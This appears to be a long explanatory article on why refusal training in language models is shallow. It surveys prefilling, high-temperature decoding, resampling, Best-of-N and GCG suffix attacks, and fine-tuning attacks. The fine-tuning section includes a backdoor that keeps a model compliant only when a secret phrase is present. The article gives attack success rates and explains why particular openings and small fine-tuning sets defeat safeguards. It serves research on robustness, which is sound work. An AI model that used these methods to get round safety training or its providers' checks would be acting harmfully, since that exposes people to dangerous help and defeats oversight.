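# Robustness to prefilled responses and robustness to fine-tuning as separate goals of safety training

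## How refusal training works, and who can change what

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Before releasing one as a chatbot, a company usually gives it safety training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. People can get around these refusals without changing the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. For example, an attacker might write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue, or might make the same request two hundred times and keep the one harmful reply. Other attacks change the weights, most often by training the model a little further on examples of compliance.

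Robustness to prefilled responses means that the model still refuses when someone else has written the start of its answer. Robustness to fine-tuning means that it still refuses after further training. Achieving one may help achieve the other, because the two weaknesses seem to share a cause. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced both to safety training that changes how an answer begins but leaves the rest mostly the same.

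### Writing one token at a time

A chat model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the request, written *x*, together with every token of the answer so far, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the calculation runs again. The probability of a whole answer *y* is therefore a product with one factor per token:

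$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\;\cdots\;\pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the token at position *t*, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it and *n*, also written $|y|$, for the number of tokens in the answer.

This calculation doesn't depend on where the earlier tokens came from, so the probabilities for the twentieth token are the same whether the model sampled the first nineteen or someone else typed them in. The model supplies only probabilities, so the output also depends on the decoding rule. The usual settings are temperature, which makes the distribution sharper or flatter; top-k, which keeps only the *k* most probable tokens; and top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. A refusal that is almost certain under one setting can be much less likely under another.

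### Teaching a model to refuse

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. Developers train the base model further to do both, to produce an aligned model.

The simpler method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal *r*, and adjust the weights to reduce this loss:

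$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

Each term in the training objective rewards the model for making the next token of the refusal more probable, given the request and the refusal so far.

Preference training works from comparisons instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers of its own, a reward signal derived from people's judgments scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate scoring step and learns from pairs of answers. For safety training the pair consists of a refusal *r* and a harmful answer *h*:

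$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer, both relative to the frozen copy.

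Training can reduce the DPO loss by making only the first token of a harmful answer unlikely, because the loss depends on that answer only through its total probability, which is the product of its token probabilities. For example, if a harmful answer is 300 tokens long, lowering the first token's probability from 0.9 to 0.0009 makes the whole answer a thousand times less likely, even if the other 299 probabilities stay the same. Qi and colleagues consider the extreme case of a hypothetical model that gives the first harmful token a probability of 0 but, once that token is present, gives the rest of the answer a probability of 1. This model never produces the answer in normal use, but always produces it when the first token is supplied.

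### What the training changes in practice

Whether real models resemble that hypothetical limiting case is an empirical question. Qi and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, and Google's Gemma-7B, because both come in a base version and an aligned one. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions across 11 kinds of misuse, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each output was harmful. The share of harmful outputs is called the attack success rate (ASR) when the model is under attack and the harmfulness rate when it is not.

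The aligned models usually refused with the same few opening words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. So the researchers gave those openings to the base models, which had no safety training, and let them continue.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful outputs, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful outputs, Gemma-7B base |
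| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest opening, both base models look about as safe as aligned ones, because text that starts with an apology and a "cannot" seldom goes on to give the instructions, and models learn that pattern in ordinary pretraining. With the shorter openings, the aligned versions gave harmful output 0% of the time, while the Llama base model still did so one time in six after "I cannot". But two or three more words shrink this gap so much that the difference between base and aligned models seems to lie in only a few tokens.

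This establishes that a shortcut is available. It does not show that safety training took it, which is why Qi and colleagues also compared the aligned and base models position by position. Their yardstick was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution *P* lies from another, *Q*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when *P* assigns probability to tokens that are improbable under *Q*. To get harmful text for the measurement, the researchers removed the safeguards from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and used it to generate a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. They then gave both models the instruction and the first part of the harmful answer, and compared their predictions for the next token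 at each position.

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Some way into a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions are close to those of a model that never had safety training. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. This may explain why writing those tokens works so well for an attacker, and why a little fine-tuning aimed at them can undo the refusals.

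*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea formally with two conditions. Up to some early position $t_1$, the aligned model's predictions match the safety training data to within a small KL divergence. Beyond some later position $t_2$, they differ only slightly from the base model's predictions. If an attacker supplies a harmful opening longer than $t_2$, nothing in the definition prevents the model from continuing as the base model would.

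The KL comparison measures every difference between a chat model and its base model, including tone and formatting, so some of the early divergence may be unrelated to refusal. It covers two model families, both small and now old. Outsiders cannot repeat it on a closed model because it requires token probabilities from both the aligned model and its base model. Researchers still treat the finding as current. For example, *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes the safety alignment of present models as shallow, though it cites Qi and colleagues for the point.

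*ShallowDefend* describes a training method in which the model first assesses the request, then produces a token that marks its decision, and then gives an answer that depends on that token. The divergence between the trained and untrained models spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. So the change is usually concentrated in the first three or four words because of how developers usually train, and a different training design can move it.

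In the conference version of their paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), who originated the idea of shallow alignment, say it is a simple explanation for various vulnerabilities but not for all of them. They also credit earlier jailbreaks with having already exploited the effect.

### Why the later tokens stay as they were

Qi and colleagues point to the training data. In SFT the model imitates answers that people have written, and no one naturally writes an answer that gives the first two steps of a dangerous procedure and then declines to go on, so the model gets no examples of what to do in the middle of a harmful answer. In RLHF the scored answers come from the model itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one. A safety recovery example, in which a harmful answer breaks off into a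 refusal, fills this gap. Qi and colleagues concede that such text is not coherent as natural language, which helps explain why ordinary data collection does not produce it.

This account fits SFT and RLHF well, but DPO less so. A DPO pair can contain a complete harmful answer, so the training reaches positions deep inside harmful text, and one might expect it to change the predictions there.

Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation that would also cover DPO. It starts from autoregressive consistency, their term for a language model's tendency to continue in the direction the text has already taken. In its idealised form, the base model becomes almost certain of each next token after some critical position, giving it a probability above 1 − ε for an arbitrarily small ε. Training changes the weights by following gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would alter the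 loss. When a model is already almost certain of a token, small changes in the scores behind its prediction barely affect the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the next-token probabilities is then smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ at the start of training, and that the late-position contributions to both the SFT and the DPO loss shrink with it. The remaining learning signal comes from the first tokens, where the base model is still uncertain.

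Lyu and colleagues checked the premise on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer. In both models, and for both kinds of answer, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off around 0.5, well short of near-certainty. They argue that 0.5 for one exact token is high in open-ended language, where many wordings would do equally well, and they present the data as support for a softer version of the assumption. That is reasonable, but with ε at 0.5 the theorem's bound no longer rules anything out, and the loss on a token with a probability of 0.5 is still sizeable. The mechanism probably explains why training affects later tokens less, but it does not show that the effect on them is close to zero.

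*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the structure of next-token training itself, whichever of the three methods a developer uses. On this view, early tokens get stronger gradients because fewer steps of computation separate them from the loss, and because they feed into every later prediction, so the parameters behind them collect contributions from many terms. If position alone were responsible, later tokens would be hard to train whatever the data contained. But if the cause is that the base model already assigns those tokens high probability, as Lyu and colleagues argue, then training should work well on a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, because the base model assigns that refusal very low probability.

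### Four levels of access

Which of these weaknesses an outsider can use depends on what the developer has handed over.

| Access | What the outsider controls | Attacks it permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat only | the wording of the request and the number of tries | manipulative or optimised requests; resampling |
| An API that accepts a partial answer or sampling settings | also the first tokens of the answer, or the temperature, top-k and top-p | prefilling attacks; decoding manipulation |
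| A fine-tuning API run by the provider | the examples used for further training | fine-tuning attacks; accidental damage from benign fine-tuning |
| Downloaded weights | everything | all of the above, and direct editing of the weights |

Resampling means drawing many answers to one request and keeping any harmful one, and it requires only a chat window. If a model opens with a refusal 99 times in 100 and the draws are independent, a hundred tries give about a 63% chance of at least one different opening. Decoding manipulation, a change to the rule that picks tokens, can raise that chance. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first tokens of the answer directly, so the opening does not depend on chance.

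With a fine-tuning API, the customer sends examples and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. A fine-tuning attack uses this to remove the model's refusals. Benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless data, can weaken them unintentionally. The provider can still screen the data, choose the training objective and test the result before anyone uses it. A customer who can fine-tune a model can't necessarily prefill its responses, because the provider can accept training data and still reject partial answers.

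Releasing the weights removes all of that control. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model. Users can write any opening, choose any decoding rule and train on any data, with no filter or monitor between them and the model. They can also use abliteration, which edits the weights without any training to delete the internal direction that carries refusal. Any remaining protection has to come from tamper resistance, the degree to which safety behaviour survives changes to the weights or the internal activations (the intermediate values the model computes as it runs).

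Providers of closed models can remove an option, and they have been doing so. In mid-2025 Anthropic, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, still recommended that developers use prefilling to enforce an output format or keep a character consistent in role-play. As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 rejects prefilled answers and developers have to omit the sampling settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. As of the same date, Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom sampling values, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, though Google Cloud offers fine-tuning of some Gemini models in preview. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027.

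## Attacks that leave the weights unchanged

Prefilling, decoding manipulation and resampling all leave the model's weights unchanged, but they differ in what the attacker controls while the model generates a response.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker fixes the first *k* tokens of the answer, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and leaves the request and the decoding rule alone. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define the attack by the first token that the model picks for itself:

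$$y_{k+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

In decoding manipulation, the attacker changes only the decoding rule, and the best-studied setting is the temperature, *T*. If the model gives token *v* a probability of π(*v*), sampling at temperature *T* uses

$$\pi_T(v) = \frac{\pi(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u \pi(u)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures flatten them. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

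In resampling, the request and the decoding rule both stay fixed. If each of *n* independent answers has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For example, if the chance *p* that an answer is harmful is 0.1% and the attacker samples *n* = 1,000 answers, the chance that every answer is harmless is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. So the attacker gets at least one harmful answer about 63% of the time, even though each answer is harmless 99.9% of the time.

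These attacks make different demands on a defence. To see why, split *p* by how the answer opens, with *o* standing for each possible opening:

$$p = \sum_{o} \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\; P(\text{harmful} \mid x, o)$$

The first factor is the chance that the model writes a given opening, and the second is the chance that an answer with that opening is harmful. Prefilling sets the first factor to 1 for an opening the attacker chooses, so only a low second factor can protect the model. Ordinary testing reveals little about the second factor for these openings, because the model almost never writes them itself. The success of resampling depends only on *p*, the total chance of a harmful answer. Decoding manipulation raises *p*, mainly by moving probability from refusals to other openings.

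Suppose a model writes a compliant opening once in 1,000 answers and then gives harmful content 60% of the time. An attacker who samples 1,000 answers has about a 45% chance of getting harmful content at least once. Making the compliant opening ten times rarer cuts this to about 6%, but an attacker who can prefill the opening still succeeds 60% of the time. If training instead lowers the 60% to 5%, resampling and prefilling each succeed about 5% of the time. Shallow safety alignment mostly makes the compliant opening rarer.

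### How rare a harmful answer has to be

To keep an attacker's chance of success below 1% over 10,000 draws, a developer needs *p*, the chance that a single draw succeeds, to be below about one in a million. Current small models are far above that on many requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models the 313 harmful requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreak wording, and drew 10,000 answers to each at a temperature of 1.

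| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even the requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 draws may not meet the one-in-a-million target, because that result is still compatible with a *p* of about 0.03%.

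Judging errors also accumulate over many draws. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, after 10,000 draws it will flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues relied on an automatic judge, so some of the increase in the table may be error. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B is probably an upper limit on that error, provided that the judge errs about equally often on all five models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, with 100 answers to each of 50 unchanged requests, the ASR was 100%, 80% or 50% depending on the judging procedure. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

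The repeated-draw formula applies to a single request, and *p* varies widely between requests. The ASR for a whole test set is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^n$ over the requests. If half the requests have a *p* of 1% and the others have a *p* of 0, the average *p* is 0.5%. Using that average in the formula gives an ASR of more than 99% after 1,000 draws, but the actual ASR is about 50%.

Measuring small probabilities by brute force takes many samples. Angell and colleagues instead make the model unsafe by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample answers from this version. They weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples, this gives usable estimates of probabilities around one in 10,000. They also found that rewording a request, with no intent to attack, can change its *p* by several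 orders of magnitude.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that exploits this sensitivity to wording. Each try randomly changes the capitalization and spelling of the request, then draws a new answer. With up to 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of 159 requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once in plain wording succeeded on 0.6%. The researchers checked every flagged answer by hand, so judging errors are less of a worry.

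Best-of-N varies the prompt as well as resampling answers, though its success rates are often quoted as evidence about resampling. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a search over prompts input-space search and a search over answers to one prompt output-space search. Best-of-N does both, and most of its success seems to come from varying the prompts. With 500 tries, Hughes and colleagues got success rates of 24% to 68% on three leading models, 3.5 to 22 times the rates from resampling answers to the unchanged request. Running the full attack at a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all the randomness in the answers, lowered success rates by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. But chance in the answers still matters. When they took prompts that had worked and drew 100 more answers to each at a temperature of 1, only about 30% of the answers were harmful.

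Hughes and colleagues also fitted a curve to how the ASR grows with the number of tries, *N*:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

Here *a* and *b* are constants estimated for each model. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the final ASR with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. ASR grows much more slowly than the formula for a single request would predict, which makes sense if the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones take thousands of tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), however, reports that success doesn't follow a clean power law, and attributes the faster growth that others had seen at large *N* to the limited size of the test sets. Either way, the curve depends on the mix of easy and hard requests in a benchmark, so a forecast from one benchmark may not hold for another.

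### Changing how tokens are picked

Raising the sampling temperature can make a rare opening much more likely. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the first token of a refusal has a probability of 99.9% and a single alternative has the other 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, the alternative rises to about 3%. If the same 0.1% is spread evenly over 100 alternatives, their combined probability rises to about 24%. To keep a single alternative at 0.1% at a temperature of 2, training must reduce its probability at a temperature of 1 to about one in a million.

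Many of the unlikely tokens sampled at high temperatures lead to nonsense, which used to limit how useful those temperatures were to an attacker. Newer sampling rules such as min-p, which drops tokens far less probable than the most likely one, keep the text coherent at higher temperatures.

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the decoding settings alone could break the safety training of open models. The exploit samples answers under many combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p, so it mixes changes to decoding with resampling. Qi and colleagues reran it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which almost never gives harmful answers under its normal settings. The attack success rate was 54.9% on HEx-PHI and 84.3% on MaliciousInstruct, the test set from the original paper.

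Newer models are more robust, though not completely. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three Gemma 4 models. They found the requests that each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled new answers to them at a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of those answers were still coherent refusals. With ten samples per request, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused requests got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Some of these requests were harmless ones that the model had refused needlessly, so the figures measure lost refusals rather than harmful answers.

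The same researchers studied how one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, stops refusing. With greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals on one harmful test set began with the same few words. At a temperature of 2, 43% of samples departed from that opening within four tokens. About half of those used some other refusal wording, and the rest matched no refusal opening on the researchers' list. One would expect this if the safety training had made one particular opening very likely.

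At ordinary temperatures, the evidence is mixed. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts at temperatures from 0 to 1, with five random seeds at each temperature. The rate of full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%, possibly because some of the text had become less coherent. But the answers also became less consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts on which the verdict changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1. This inconsistency helps an attacker who can ask many times, even if the average compliance rate is low. However, much of the inconsistency came from borderline cases, with 89% of the copyright-related prompts unstable and none of the self-harm prompts.

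*Code Red!* (2025) tuned temperature, top-p, top-k and a repetition penalty over ten rounds per model to make ten models as harmful as possible on programming tasks, and found little effect. *SafeChain* (2025) found a clearer effect in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The safety score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while top-p and top-k made no significant difference. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the rate of unsafe answers from OLMo-3-7B on one test suite stayed between 3% and 4% up to a temperature of 1. It reached 8.3% at 1.3 and fell to 5.7% at 1.6, where the output had started to degrade.

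Changing the temperature within the normal range probably has little effect on its own. The large effects come at temperatures well above 1, or when the attacker also samples many answers.

### Writing the opening for the model

Qi and colleagues tested prefilling on Llama-2-7B-Chat by supplying the first *k* tokens of harmful answers they had generated for HEx-PHI. The attack success rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the effect appears by the fifth token, which fits the idea that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. But the rate levels off well below 100%. With 40 tokens supplied, the model still did not produce harmful output in 43% of cases, so either some protection remained in the later tokens or the model failed to give a useful answer.

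Prefilling still works on much newer models. Struppek and colleagues, at the non-profit FAR.AI, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They prefilled responses with 23 kinds of opening, using five versions of each for every request. An attack counted as successful only if two automatic judges both rated the answer as strong help with the harmful request. For comparison, they sampled 115 answers to each request without a prefill, the same number as with prefills (23 × 5). This also tested whether repeated sampling alone could produce harmful answers.

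| Model | No prefill, 115 draws | Best single kind of opening, 5 draws | All 23 kinds of opening, 115 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B (0528) | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-2507-Instruct 235B | 0.6% | 87.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 235B | 1.7% | 43.0% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, opening placed in its reasoning | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |

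The third row shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ. Over 115 plain draws, Qwen3-2507-Instruct gave a harmful answer to one of the 179 requests. With prefilling, it did so for 96.6% of them. The model had come to begin harmful answers very rarely on its own, but its behaviour after a harmful opening had hardly improved.

In most model families, the larger versions were about as vulnerable as the smaller ones. Among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the attack success rate rose from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion.

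The choice of prefilled opening mattered much more. Across six recent models, a generic offer to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, an offer that named the request on 47.1%, and the most effective kind on 73.7%. A developer who tests a model only against generic offers would therefore greatly overestimate its robustness.

Success is harder to define for attacks on reasoning models. The researchers usually placed the prefilled opening at the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models then tended to write the harmful content in their reasoning and often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count these cases as successes because the content was detailed and well organised. That seems right for open-weight models, since anyone running one can read its reasoning. A service that showed only the final answer would expose less,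 but the model would still have refused too late, after writing the instructions.

GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, did much better when the prefilled opening was in its reasoning. The larger model usually explained why the request was not allowed and then refused, which kept the attack success rate (ASR) to 25%. But when the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, the ASR was at least 99% for both sizes of GPT-OSS. The resistance seems to have come from the reasoning, which someone who controls the output format can skip.

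For almost every kind of opening, skipping the reasoning lowered the model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2%. This loss is a weak deterrent to attackers, because many harmful requests call for facts more than for reasoning. An opening tailored to GPT-OSS also reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.2% and lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points. Tailoring worked on Qwen3-Next Thinking too, where it raised the best ASR for a single opening from 32.4% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short.

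The percentages depend on automatic judges that often disagree. For GPT-OSS-120B with no prefill, one judge flagged a harmful answer to 46.9% of requests, the other to 7.8%, and both judges flagged one to only 0.6%. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, and most requests were general questions that needed little technical reasoning. An attacker may therefore get less real help than the percentages suggest, but these limitations don't explain the rise from 0.6% to 96.6% under the same two judges.

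### Prompt suffixes that aim for the same opening

An attacker who can't prefill may still be able to get the model to write the opening itself. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request. A search program picks those tokens to minimise

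$$L(s) = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, s)$$

where *s* is the suffix and *a* is an affirmative opening that restates the request. The program never looks at the rest of the answer. The researchers expected that a model which had begun by agreeing would carry on, and in 2023 it often did: the attack produced harmful behaviour from the open model Vicuna on 99 of 100 test cases. Suffixes that they found on open models also worked on some closed ones.

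Qi and colleagues describe this as an indirect form of prefilling. The attacker changes only the request, so the attack needs the same access as a manipulative prompt, but like prefilling, it depends on the model's weakness after the first few tokens. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, they measured an ASR of 36.5% on HEx-PHI and 65.6% on AdvBench, the test set from the original paper.

Later models often start to comply but then don't give the help requested. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) reports 800 GCG attacks on four models. The researchers labelled the answers by hand and counted only complete and realistic help as a success. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 usually began with the affirmative opening and then gave an incomplete or off-topic answer. Prefilling that opening eliminated the refusals but did not raise the success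 rate much, so the problem was the opening the attacks targeted. When the attacks instead targeted openings that had worked well as prefills, the success rate on Llama-3 rose from about 15% to at least 70%. This supports the comparison with prefilling and agrees with the large differences between openings that Struppek and colleagues found.

The comparison is incomplete, though. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 suffixes for the small model Gemma2-2B and found that many made prefilling attacks more successful. The attacker had already supplied an affirmative opening in those attacks, so these suffixes must do more than produce one.

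They then blocked the flow of information inside the model from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the answer. Nearly all the attacks that had worked now failed, even when they forced the answer to begin with an affirmative word. When they prefilled a full affirmative opening, the block still defeated more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. The suffix must therefore also change how the model processes the request, making a given opening more likely to lead to harmful content. Training a model to recover from harmful openings may not be enough to stop such an attack, because the suffix is still in the prompt when the model has to recover.

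## Attacks that change the weights

A fine-tuning attack trains a model a little further on requests paired with answers that the attacker chooses, so that it stops refusing. The attack uses the same loss as ordinary supervised fine-tuning and differs only in its data. A prefilling attack leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can make a compliant opening more likely, harmful content more likely after a given opening, or both. The attacker can then get harmful answers with a plain request under default settings.

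### What the attacker trains on

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's API, and Llama-2-7B-Chat on several kinds of data. The most direct kind paired harmful requests with answers that complied. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its rate of harmful outputs on 330 test instructions from 1.8% to 88.8%. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the model had stopped refusing harmful requests in general, not just the ten it was trained on.

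Identity training uses examples with no harmful content that teach the model to describe itself as an obedient assistant and to begin its answers by agreeing. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged their ten examples. They tested the trained models with the system prompt from the training data, but that prompt alone can't explain the harmful outputs, because the original models gave none with it.

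An attacker can also plant a backdoor, using training data in which the model refuses harmful requests unless they contain a secret phrase. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful outputs 4.2% of the time without the phrase and 63.3% of the time with it. A provider that tests the model without knowing the phrase would probably conclude that it is safe.

To study benign fine-tuning, the researchers used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers.

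| Training data | Harmful outputs before and after, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmful outputs before and after, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful answers | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Both models are now old, but later ones have not proved safer. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards from commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and that several newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones.

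The subject of the fine-tuning data is a poor guide to how much it will weaken a model's refusals. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about cyberattacks and one about harmful requests in general. The general set weakened the model's refusal of malicious coding requests the most, with attack success rates between 92% and 98% on three benchmarks. A provider that screened only for dangerous code would have missed the most damaging set.

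### Why a few steps are enough

Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples can undo safety training that used far more data. To see how, Qi and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on shallow alignment, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers and measured the loss and its gradient at each token position. Both were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

This pattern follows from how the loss is calculated. If the model gives the target token a probability *p*, the loss at that position is −log *p*, and its derivative with respect to the token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is *p* − 1. At a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 and the derivative is close to −1, so training pushes the score up strongly. At 0.5, the loss is 0.7 and the push is half as strong, and at 0.99 there is almost no push.

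An aligned model gives the first token of a harmful answer a very low probability but gives most of the later tokens fairly high probabilities. A fine-tuning attack therefore mainly changes the probabilities of the opening tokens, where safety training also had most of its effect.

The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps of fine-tuning, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Qi and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model answer the HEx-PHI instructions and computed its KL divergence from the original model at each token of those answers. The two models differed most at the early tokens.

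Large gradients at the start of a response show where the training signal is strongest, but they don't prove that the later changes are harmless. The same researchers got better evidence by penalising changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning, and the model kept most of its refusals. So for these attacks on these models, the change to the opening seems to cause most of the loss of refusals.

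### Why harmless data has a similar effect

Qi and colleagues found the same concentration of large gradients at the first tokens when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless tasks, writing database queries and summarising chats. They suggest that this happens because the chat model had learned to begin ordinary answers with a friendly stock phrase, whereas the answers in both datasets start straight away. The model gives the first tokens of these answers a low probability, which produces a large loss. The resulting updates may also affect the first tokens of refusals, although no example in the data involves a refusal.

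The timing fits this explanation. After ten steps the ASR had reached 13.6% on the database task and 22.1% on the summaries, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 14.9% and 25.5%. About nine-tenths of the damage came while the model was still unlearning its opening phrase. But Qi and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. The damage also varies a lot by task and model. Training on grade-school mathematics raised Llama's ASR only to 3.3%. Gemma hardly changed on any of the three tasks, but its learning rate was a quarter as large, so it's hard to tell whether the model or the lower rate made the difference.

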